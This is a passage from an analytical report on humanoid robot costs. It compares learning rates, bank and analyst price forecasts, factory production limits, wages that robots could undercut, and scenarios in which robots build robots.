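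MacAskill and Moorhouse also overstate the final total. They equate 100,000-fold growth with output of a billion robots a year and a cumulative total of 10 billion. But if output doubled every year until it reached a billion, the cumulative total would be only about 2 billion. Going from 21,000 to 2 billion takes 16.5 doublings, so the two errors almost cancel and the answer is still about $2,500.

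Todd counts yearly instead of cumulative output, which makes little difference if output grows at a steady rate.

Many forecasters, including the investment bank William Blair, assume a starting cost of $100,000 per humanoid. Bank of America Institute estimates that the parts cost $90,000 to $100,000 for a pilot-stage humanoid but only $35,000 for a Chinese-built one. Unitree's average humanoid cost about $8,900 to make in 2025. The table applies the 20% learning rate to each of these costs.

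| Starting cost | After 10 doublings | After 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,700 | $2,500 |
| $35,000 | $3,800 | $860 |
| $8,900 | $960 | $220 |

A 35 kg robot at $220 would cost about $6 per kilogram, less than a washing machine. A forecaster therefore can't start from the price of the cheapest current robot, apply solar power's learning rate and extend the curve that far. Makers have moved from custom prototypes to standard designs, so the industry has probably already made some of the savings that a forecast starting at $100,000 would include.

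**Learning rate.** This input matters most. The table starts every calculation at $100,000.

| Learning rate | After 10 doublings | After 16.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the bottom of Todd's range | $59,900 | $42,700 |
| 6.9%, Unitree's humanoids in 2024–2025 | $48,900 | $30,500 |
| 11.5%, the starting rate in the component forecast | $29,500 | $13,200 |
| 20%, the rate in both calculations | $10,700 | $2,500 |
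| 24%, solar panels from 1976 to 2019 | $6,400 | $1,050 |
| 40%, the top of Todd's range | $600 | $21 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse take their 20% learning rate from the Our World in Data article on solar panels, but the price series in that article gives about 24%. At that rate, their robot would cost less than half as much.

With Unitree's $8,900 as the starting point instead, and its 6.9% learning rate, 16.6 doublings give about $2,700, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's result. The agreement is a coincidence, since their starting cost is 11 times higher and their learning rate is three times higher. Unitree's figures also describe mostly small robots without working hands.

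Todd's $1,000 estimate treats a robot as 10% of a car. Todd's own weights, 80 kg for a robot and 1,500 kg for a car, make it about 5%, which would halve the estimate. But a robot contains far more precision machinery per kilogram, which would raise it. The rough floor from weight for a 70 kg robot was $1,400 to $4,200, so prices of $2,000 and $2,500 are possible but would require robots to become about as cheap per kilogram as cars or power tools.

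A floor also gives no date. On Todd's curve, the cost reaches $2,000 after 17.5 doublings, when factories have built about 4 billion humanoids.

### The learning rates behind the banks' forecasts

Together, bank forecasts of cost and sales imply a learning rate. Bank of America Institute's yearly shipment figures add up to 23,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and 2.9 million by the end of 2030, which is seven doublings. The institute forecasts that the cost of a humanoid's parts will fall by about half over that time, or roughly 10% per doubling.

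Longport's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), a summary of a call about the parts supplier Schaeffler, similarly projects that yearly humanoid sales will rise 30-fold between 2025 and 2030, while the cost of parts per robot falls from $50,000 to $33,000.

| Forecast | Fall in cost or price | Doublings | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2025–2030 | 51% | 7.0 | 10% |
| Schaeffler call, 2025–2030 | 34% | 4.9 | 8% |
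| Morgan Stanley, rich countries, 2024–2050 | 75% | At least 17.6 | At most 8% |

The Morgan Stanley row assumes 5,000 humanoids built by the end of 2024 and uses the bank's forecast of 1 billion in use by 2050. The Schaeffler row assumes that cumulative production grows as fast as yearly sales.

All three rates are at most half of Todd's and close to the 7% to 13% calculated from Unitree's production costs for 2024–2025. Forecasters who use a single curve therefore expect much faster learning than those who price the parts. The earlier component forecast also gave a slower rate.

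### Why forecasts for the same year differ

*The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) describes investment banks' estimates of the humanoid market as "four numbers that do not obviously describe the same industry." Price forecasts vary just as much, mainly because they cover different things.

Roland Berger's study forecasts that in 2035 the parts will cost $3,900 for an entry-level robot and $11,000 for a full-size one. It forecasts a price of $20,000 to $30,000 for the full-size robot, including the cost of training it. Within this one forecast, the highest figure is almost eight times the lowest.

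The range for 2030 is equally wide.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Under $17,000 | Parts for a robot built in China (Bank of America) |
| About $34,000 | Average revenue per robot in China's market (Morgan Stanley) |
| $37,000 | Average selling price (IDTechEx) |
| About $136,000 | Price in a rich country (Morgan Stanley) |

The $34,000 figure is Morgan Stanley's forecast of a $15 billion Chinese market divided by its forecast of 446,000 shipments, both reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The $136,000 figure is interpolated between Morgan Stanley's forecasts of $150,000 for 2028 and $50,000 for 2050, assuming the price falls by the same percentage each year.

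Much of the difference between the figures disappears when they are compared on the same basis. Materials were 82% of Unitree's cost of sales in 2025, so $17,000 of parts implies a production cost of about $20,700. At UBTECH's gross margin of 38%, the robot would sell for about $33,000, almost the same as Morgan Stanley's figure for China and close to IDTechEx's.

Most of the remaining gap between the Chinese and rich-country forecasts depends on where the parts come from. Chinese components cost roughly a third as much as those made elsewhere, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley*. If using parts made elsewhere raised the price of the whole robot in proportion, the Chinese forecast of $33,000 would become about $100,000, leaving a difference of about a third.

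Average prices also depend on which robots the forecaster counts. The research firm Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, of which 6,000 were full-size machines with embodied AI, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). The rest included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models. If the full-size robots cost $100,000 each and the others $10,000, the average would be $25,000.

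Goldman's and IDTechEx's recent prices probably differ because they are averages over different mixes of robots. If IDTechEx's average fell at a steady rate from 2024 to 2030, it would have been about $95,000 in 2025, more than twice Goldman's $41,800. IDTechEx's forecast focuses on car factories, warehouses and homes, while most humanoids sold in 2025 went to research, education and entertainment.

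### How the earlier forecasts have done

Goldman made the earliest of these forecasts in *Humanoid Robots: Sooner Than You Might Think*. Its analysts wrote that makers would need to cut production costs by 15% to 20% a year for a humanoid to pay for itself in two years. About a year later, in January 2024, Du and Isayama (2024) estimated in *Humanoid Robot* that costs had fallen by about 40% in a single year, from $250,000 to $150,000 for the most advanced robots and from $50,000 to $30,000 for the simplest.

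Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) describes the 15% to 20% cost decline as what its analysts had expected. The earlier article, however, presented that decline as a condition for robots to be worth buying, so a faster decline is weak evidence about the accuracy of Goldman's cost forecasts. The 40% decline is also an analysts' estimate, not a record of what makers spent.

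Du and Isayama attribute the fall mainly to a change of suppliers and parts. Makers had been using the best-performing components, as laboratories do, but could now choose cheaper ones from more suppliers, many of them in China. Better designs and new production methods also helped. For example, one type of screw became much cheaper when suppliers began cutting it mechanically instead of eroding the metal with electric sparks.

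Experience in building robots probably contributed little to the fall in Goldman's figures. At Denain and Rivière's growth rate, the industry had built roughly 300 humanoids by the end of 2022 and 1,300 by the end of 2023. Cumulative output therefore doubled about twice, so a curve drawn through Goldman's figures would show a learning rate of 23%, almost the same as for solar panels. But a maker can save money only once by replacing laboratory-grade parts with cheaper ones, and some of the cheaper parts may have performed less well.

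Later estimates do not show which rate of decline was right. If the cost of an advanced robot had kept falling by 40% a year, it would have been $54,000 in 2025. At 15% to 20% a year, it would have been $96,000 to $108,000. Bank of America Institute's estimate of $90,000 to $100,000 for pilot-stage robots fits the slower decline, but its estimate of $35,000 for a Chinese-built robot is lower than even the faster decline would give.

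Forecasters have overestimated the cost of simple robots. The five H1s that Unitree sold in 2023 cost about $10,000 each to make, a third of Goldman's lowest estimate for that year. Roland Berger expects an entry-level humanoid 120 to 140 cm tall to cost $8,000 to $10,000 in 2035, but Unitree already sells the 123 cm R1 from $4,900. The R1 has no hands, but they account for only $333 of the parts cost in Roland Berger's entry-level estimate. ARK made the opposite error with industrial arms and underestimated their cost.

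Morgan Stanley's figure of $200,000 for 2024 was more than five times Unitree's average price that year. By May 2026 the bank's analysts were citing a Unitree average of about $25,000, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The $200,000 figure is closer to the price of robots meant for work, since Agility's largest order comes to $300,000 per robot, which may include services.

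Shipment forecasts have been more accurate than price forecasts. Goldman Sachs had expected about 20,000 humanoids to ship in 2025 and later estimated 15,000 to 20,000, according to Taibo. Other firms counted 13,000 to 16,000.

Recent price cuts only partly reflect lower production costs. The cheapest two-legged humanoid in China now sells for 9,998 yuan (about $1,450), 凤凰网 reports. An industry insider told the site that cheaper Chinese parts explain 40% to 50% of such low prices, and that the rest comes from makers charging less to win users and data. A consultant who has assessed humanoid suppliers compared the difference between these robots and industrial ones to that between "toys and tools". Makers of industrial robots, including Inovance and Efort, raised their prices in 2026, mostly by 5% to 15%.

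RethinkX treats the same kind of evidence as proof of a steep experience curve. It cites the fall in one manufacturer's average price from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. The figures match those of Unitree, which cut its price mostly by lowering its margin. RethinkX also dates the 40% cost fall reported by Goldman to 2025, although Goldman published it in January 2024. The wrong date makes a one-time switch to cheaper parts look like a current trend.

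## What the price trajectories imply for the timing of physical automation

An experience curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. Forecasting when robots will spread therefore also requires forecasting production, which depends on when robots become worth buying.

### How fast production could grow

Extending current trends would give about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider that speculative because today's growth starts from a tiny base. They instead ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged. For comparison, they collected cases in which a war abruptly raised demand for a manufactured product.

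| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
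| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times |

In the most comparable cases, a demand surge multiplied the yearly growth factor of output by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply this to a surge at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. At that pace output grows about 2.5 times a year, and a surge would raise this to between 3.5 and 5.5 times. After three years, output would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

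The upper end of that range looks too high. No industry in the table grew by more than 4.65 times a year, and synthetic rubber grew that fast from almost nothing. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the industry took four years to build.

Denain and Rivière also estimate what factories could physically produce, and get lower numbers. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they expect a well-funded robot factory in China to take six to nine months. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, the equivalent of 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building these factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

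The floor space estimate assumes that Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year, and at that rate, 10 million humanoids would need 12 to 40 times as much space as estimated. The assumption is still reasonable for a mature factory, because it implies about as many robots per square foot as car plants make vehicles.

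In one forecast, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, given that much of 2028 would go into building factories. A rate of 5 to 10 million is plausible if the supply of reducers grows quickly, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands. These figures assume that a surge happens at the end of 2027 and that people, rather than very advanced AI, run the expansion.

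### A billion robots from car factories

Todd estimates robot production by weight and gets a much larger number. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If car makers switched half of that capacity to 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd thinks the switch might take less than five years, since car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

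At Denain and Rivière's floor-space densities, the plants that now make 90 million cars a year would make about 80 million humanoids, roughly a tenth of the 840 million estimate. Parts are an even bigger obstacle. At 22 reducers each, 840 million humanoids would need over 18 billion reducers a year, more than 1,000 times current output, and car plants do not make precision reducers. Todd acknowledges that some component could become the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing to check the idea.

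If car plants aren't converted to make robots, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years with output doubling every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. At 30% annual growth, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. Todd also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past.

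### What a robot would cost at the end of 2030

Each production rate implies a cumulative total, which determines the cost at a given learning rate. The table assumes that factories have built 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and about 200,000 by the end of 2027, and that output then grows steadily to the rate in the first column. The learning rates are roughly those of Unitree's humanoids (7%), the component forecast (12%) and solar power (20%).

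| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Humanoids built by then | Doublings since 2025 | Cost left at 7% | Cost left at 12% | Cost left at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 6.7 | 62% | 43% | 23% |
| 3 million | 3.3 million | 7.3 | 59% | 39% | 20% |
| 7 million | 6 million | 8.2 | 55% | 35% | 16% |
| 15 million | 10.5 million | 9.0 | 52% | 32% | 14% |

Making ten times as many robots a year changes the cost less than raising the learning rate from 7% to 12% does. A forecaster who gets production badly wrong can therefore still get the price roughly right, and a good price forecast is little help in predicting how many robots there will be.

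### The wages that robots could undercut

The table assumes that 6 million humanoids exist by the end of 2030 and that prices have fallen by the same percentage as costs. It applies that price decline to two current robots, Unitree's small G1 at $13,500 and a robot at the $300,000 implied by Agility's largest order. As in the earlier hourly examples, each robot is assumed to work 15,000 hours over its life at half a person's speed, with one technician looking after ten robots. The technician costs $40 an hour in a rich country and $8 in a middle-income one.

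| Robot | Price | Cost per human-equivalent hour, rich country | Middle-income country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, today | $13,500 | $9.80 | $3.40 |
| Small, 7% learning rate | $7,400 | $9.00 | $2.60 |
| Small, 12% | $4,700 | $8.60 | $2.20 |
| Small, 20% | $2,200 | $8.30 | $1.90 |
| Industrial, today | $300,000 | $48.00 | $41.60 |
| Industrial, 7% | $165,000 | $30.00 | $23.60 |
| Industrial, 12% | $105,000 | $22.00 | $15.60 |
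| Industrial, 20% | $48,000 | $14.40 | $8.00 |

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar put the pay of American labourers at $13 to $26 an hour in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At a 7% learning rate, the industrial robot would cost more than these labourers. At 12% it would undercut only the better-paid ones, and at 20% it would undercut most of them. It would not compete with a $6-an-hour worker in a middle-income country at any of the three rates.

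The small robot already looks cheaper than all of these workers, but it has no working hands. Its low hourly cost will matter only when a robot at that price can do a labourer's job. A further price cut would save an employer in a rich country at most $1.50 an hour.

Six million robots would also replace less than 1% of the billions of people who do physical work. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half human speed does as much as 1.25 people who each work 2,000 hours, so six million could do the work of 7.5 million people. That is slightly more than the roughly 7 million American jobs covered by Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of employment forecasts. If the robots instead worked ten-hour weekday shifts, as Figure's did at BMW, and at a quarter of human speed, they would replace about 2 million people.

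### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar consider what happens when AI and robots can do every job involved in making more robots, including building the factories. The number of robots could then grow without more human workers, and growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. They call this an industrial explosion.

They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human manual workers. AI might double the output of the average worker and triple that of the average firm, and the manual workforce might double as people who lose office jobs join it. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. Robots would take over as these gains ran out.

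Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double at first, one of which starts from today's factories. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If they made only more buildings and machines, that stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times faster, cutting the doubling time to a year or less.

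The other method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between one and two years to account for building the factories and the expense of rushed construction. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

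That estimate depends heavily on how much work each robot can do. A robot working at half human speed for 5,000 hours a year would do only $50,000 worth of work at the same wage. It would take two years to earn back a price of $100,000 and six years to earn back $300,000, twice its assumed three-year life. The wage would probably also fall as millions of robots competed for the same work.

Growth accelerates because of the experience curve. The growth rate doubles when robots become twice as easy to make, because the same number of robots can then make twice as many new ones. Davidson and Hadshar think robots will get that much easier to make after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, which corresponds to learning rates of 50% to 13%. They base this on other industries and say of robots that "we don't have trustworthy data on that". The only figure for robots in their list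 is the 50% learning rate that ARK used in its failed forecast for industrial arms. Unitree's learning rate of 6.9% would mean almost ten doublings.

Some of their other figures aren't comparable either. Their figure of 0.2 doublings for Moore's law comes from a study that counts research spending instead of units produced. Memory chips, with a learning rate of 38% per doubling of production, take about 1.4 doublings to halve in cost.

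The effect of the learning rate is easy to calculate. If the first doubling takes T years and each later one is shorter by the learning rate L, then n doublings take:

years = T × (1 − (1 − L)ⁿ) / L

Going from 6 million robots to 1 billion takes 7.4 doublings.

| Learning rate | Doublings to halve the cost | Years to 1 billion robots if the first doubling takes 1 year | If it takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
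| 0% | Never | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 7% | 9.6 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 12% | 5.4 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Raising the learning rate from 7% to 20% saves about as much time as cutting the first doubling from 2 years to 16 months. Neither change matters until robots can do nearly all the work of making robots, because any step that still needs people would limit the pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that equipment could impose a similar limit if machine tools or power stations improve more slowly than robots.

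Davidson and Hadshar think that robots could eventually double in number every few days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss weekly doublings, and the limits that natural resources would set, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* An experience curve for today's humanoids provides almost no evidence about robots that could multiply this quickly.

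Other researchers who assume that robots can build robots arrive at much later dates. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), by a team from Milan, Exeter and Rockefeller universities, models robots as a growing population. According to 최 (2026), in *2083년에 무슨 일이?*, the team expects humanoids to outnumber people and exceed 10 billion in the 2080s, provided there are enough parts and electricity. If the 6 million robots of 2030 doubled every year, they would reach 10 billion around 2041, four decades earlier.

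### Whether smarter designers learn faster

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, objected that the estimate of one to five doublings comes from industries run by people. He argued that a superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice, so its costs should fall further with each doubling.

Davidson replied that such an AI might learn ten times as much from each robot it built, but that this would be a one-time gain. The robot population would reach a given doubling time at 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, and after that costs would fall at the same rate per doubling as before.

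Kokotajlo asked whether a factory run by ten-year-olds would simply need to build ten times as many robots to match Tesla's price. Davidson thought the children would stop improving altogether at some point. Kokotajlo also pointed out that modern engineers can design a working rope bridge on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that new methods of learning could give AI a very large advantage, which might look like a steeper experience curve if it arrived gradually.

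A one-time tenfold gain in learning is equivalent to 3.3 doublings of cumulative production, which cuts the cost by about 52% at a learning rate of 20%. Raising the learning rate from 20% to 30% instead saves less at first but more after five or six doublings, and the proportional gap keeps growing. After the 8.2 doublings in the 2030 example, the cost falls to 8% of today's with the one-time gain and 5% with the higher learning rate, so the choice between the two views matters mainly for later decades.

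The history of solar panels gives some support to Kokotajlo's view. Most of the fall in their cost came from research, so an AI that did better research might make robots cheaper without building many more of them. But researchers still had to test new designs, and physical tests take time however clever the designer is.

### Limits on adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat such obstacles as the starting point for analysis, and ask whether trials could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as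 Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed society profoundly.

Industrial arms have saved labour in car factories for decades, yet production of them now doubles only about every eight years, partly because a buyer has to rearrange the work around each arm. Humanoids have reached few workplaces so far. Fortune (2026) cites a projection by Counterpoint that 72% of humanoid installations by 2027 will be in warehouses, car making and other manufacturing. By Counterpoint's count, only about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and warehouses.

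Safety could delay humanoids even where they work well. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains that walking robots are dangerous near people, even though robots passed his test of everyday tasks within months. A walking robot has to swing a leg forward very fast to catch itself when it starts to fall, and it falls over if it loses power. He prefers arms on a wheeled base, and thinks humanoid makers are hoping their robots become so valuable that society creates a new safety class for them.

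Brooks makes a similar point about scale, using self-driving taxis as an example. A company can satisfy its first few dozen customers and still face a far harder job building the supply chains, deployments and customer support for a whole country.

These obstacles would matter less in the case Davidson and Hadshar describe. A company that uses robots to make robots is its own customer, can design a new factory around the robots and can keep people away from them. Homes and hospitals offer none of these advantages. The same robot could therefore spread quickly through new factories but take decades to become common in hospitals.

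### Forecasts for particular robot abilities

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has several questions about robots, including a series written with Epoch AI. The groups of forecasters are small, so their forecasts are rough.

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
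| Commercially available robots can build a personal computer alone | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 | December 2026 |
| Humanoids sold for household tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |

The Metaculus forecast for a robot under $20,000 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Unitree already sells humanoids for much less than that, so the remaining doubt must be mostly about whether a cheap robot will learn new tasks from video. The Metaculus forecast for when a robot will build a computer depends on precise assembly, where large pre-trained models have the weakest public record.

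The Metaculus forecast of 3.47 million household humanoids is hard to reconcile with the production estimates. Even at the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, factories would have built only 3.3 million humanoids of all kinds by the end of 2030. Reaching the forecast would require both a surge in demand and a preference for placing robots in homes over factories.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower AI progress. Those predictions mostly concerned software, whereas ARK's sales forecast for industrial arms was far too high.

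### Whether capability, production or price moves the date most

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee debate whether the problem with robots is their brains, their bodies or how few of them there are. Lee argues that the humanoids on sale are far worse than people at handling objects. A robot's speed, which depends on both its brain and its body, also determines how cheap it has to become.

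The table gives the number of humanoids the industry would have to build, counting from 21,000, before the $300,000 industrial robot became cheaper than a worker who costs $20 an hour. It assumes the same supervision as before.

| Robot's speed | Price at which it breaks even | At a 7% learning rate | At 12% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a person's | $15,000 | Never, in practice | 240 billion | 230 million |
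| Half | $90,000 | 2 billion | 14 million | 890,000 |
| The same as a person's | $240,000 | 180,000 | 71,000 | 42,000 |

At a 12% learning rate, raising a robot's speed from half to full human speed has the same effect as building another 14 million robots. That number would shrink in proportion if expensive industrial humanoids had their own experience curve with a smaller starting total, but speed would matter just as much.

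Once robots are cheap enough, the timing of physical automation depends on what they can do and how quickly factories can make them. Suppose robots become widely useful at the end of 2027, factories are making 7 million a year by the end of 2030, and output then doubles every year. If each robot does the work of 1.25 people, 80 million robots could do the work of 100 million people by about January 2034. The next table changes one assumption at a time and does not account for robots wearing out.

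| Change | When robots do the work of 100 million people |
|---|---|
| None | January 2034 |
| Useful robots arrive five years later | Up to January 2039 |
| Factories make 1.5 million a year at the end of 2030, not 7 million | Early 2036 |
| Output doubles every two years after 2030 | Mid-2035 |
| Robots work at a quarter of human speed | January 2035 |
| Small robots have a learning rate of 7%, not 20% | No change in rich countries |

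The delay in useful robots moves the date most, by up to five years, though perhaps somewhat less because makers would keep expanding in the meantime to serve research and entertainment. The arrival date of useful robots is also more uncertain than production, because roboticists and robot makers disagree by years about when humanoids will handle objects well.

Price matters more for expensive industrial humanoids and in middle-income countries. A humanoid that works at half human speed and needs one $8-an-hour technician for every ten robots has to cost less than about $33,000 to undercut a $6-an-hour worker. A $300,000 robot would reach that price after about 10 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%, and after about 30 at 7%.
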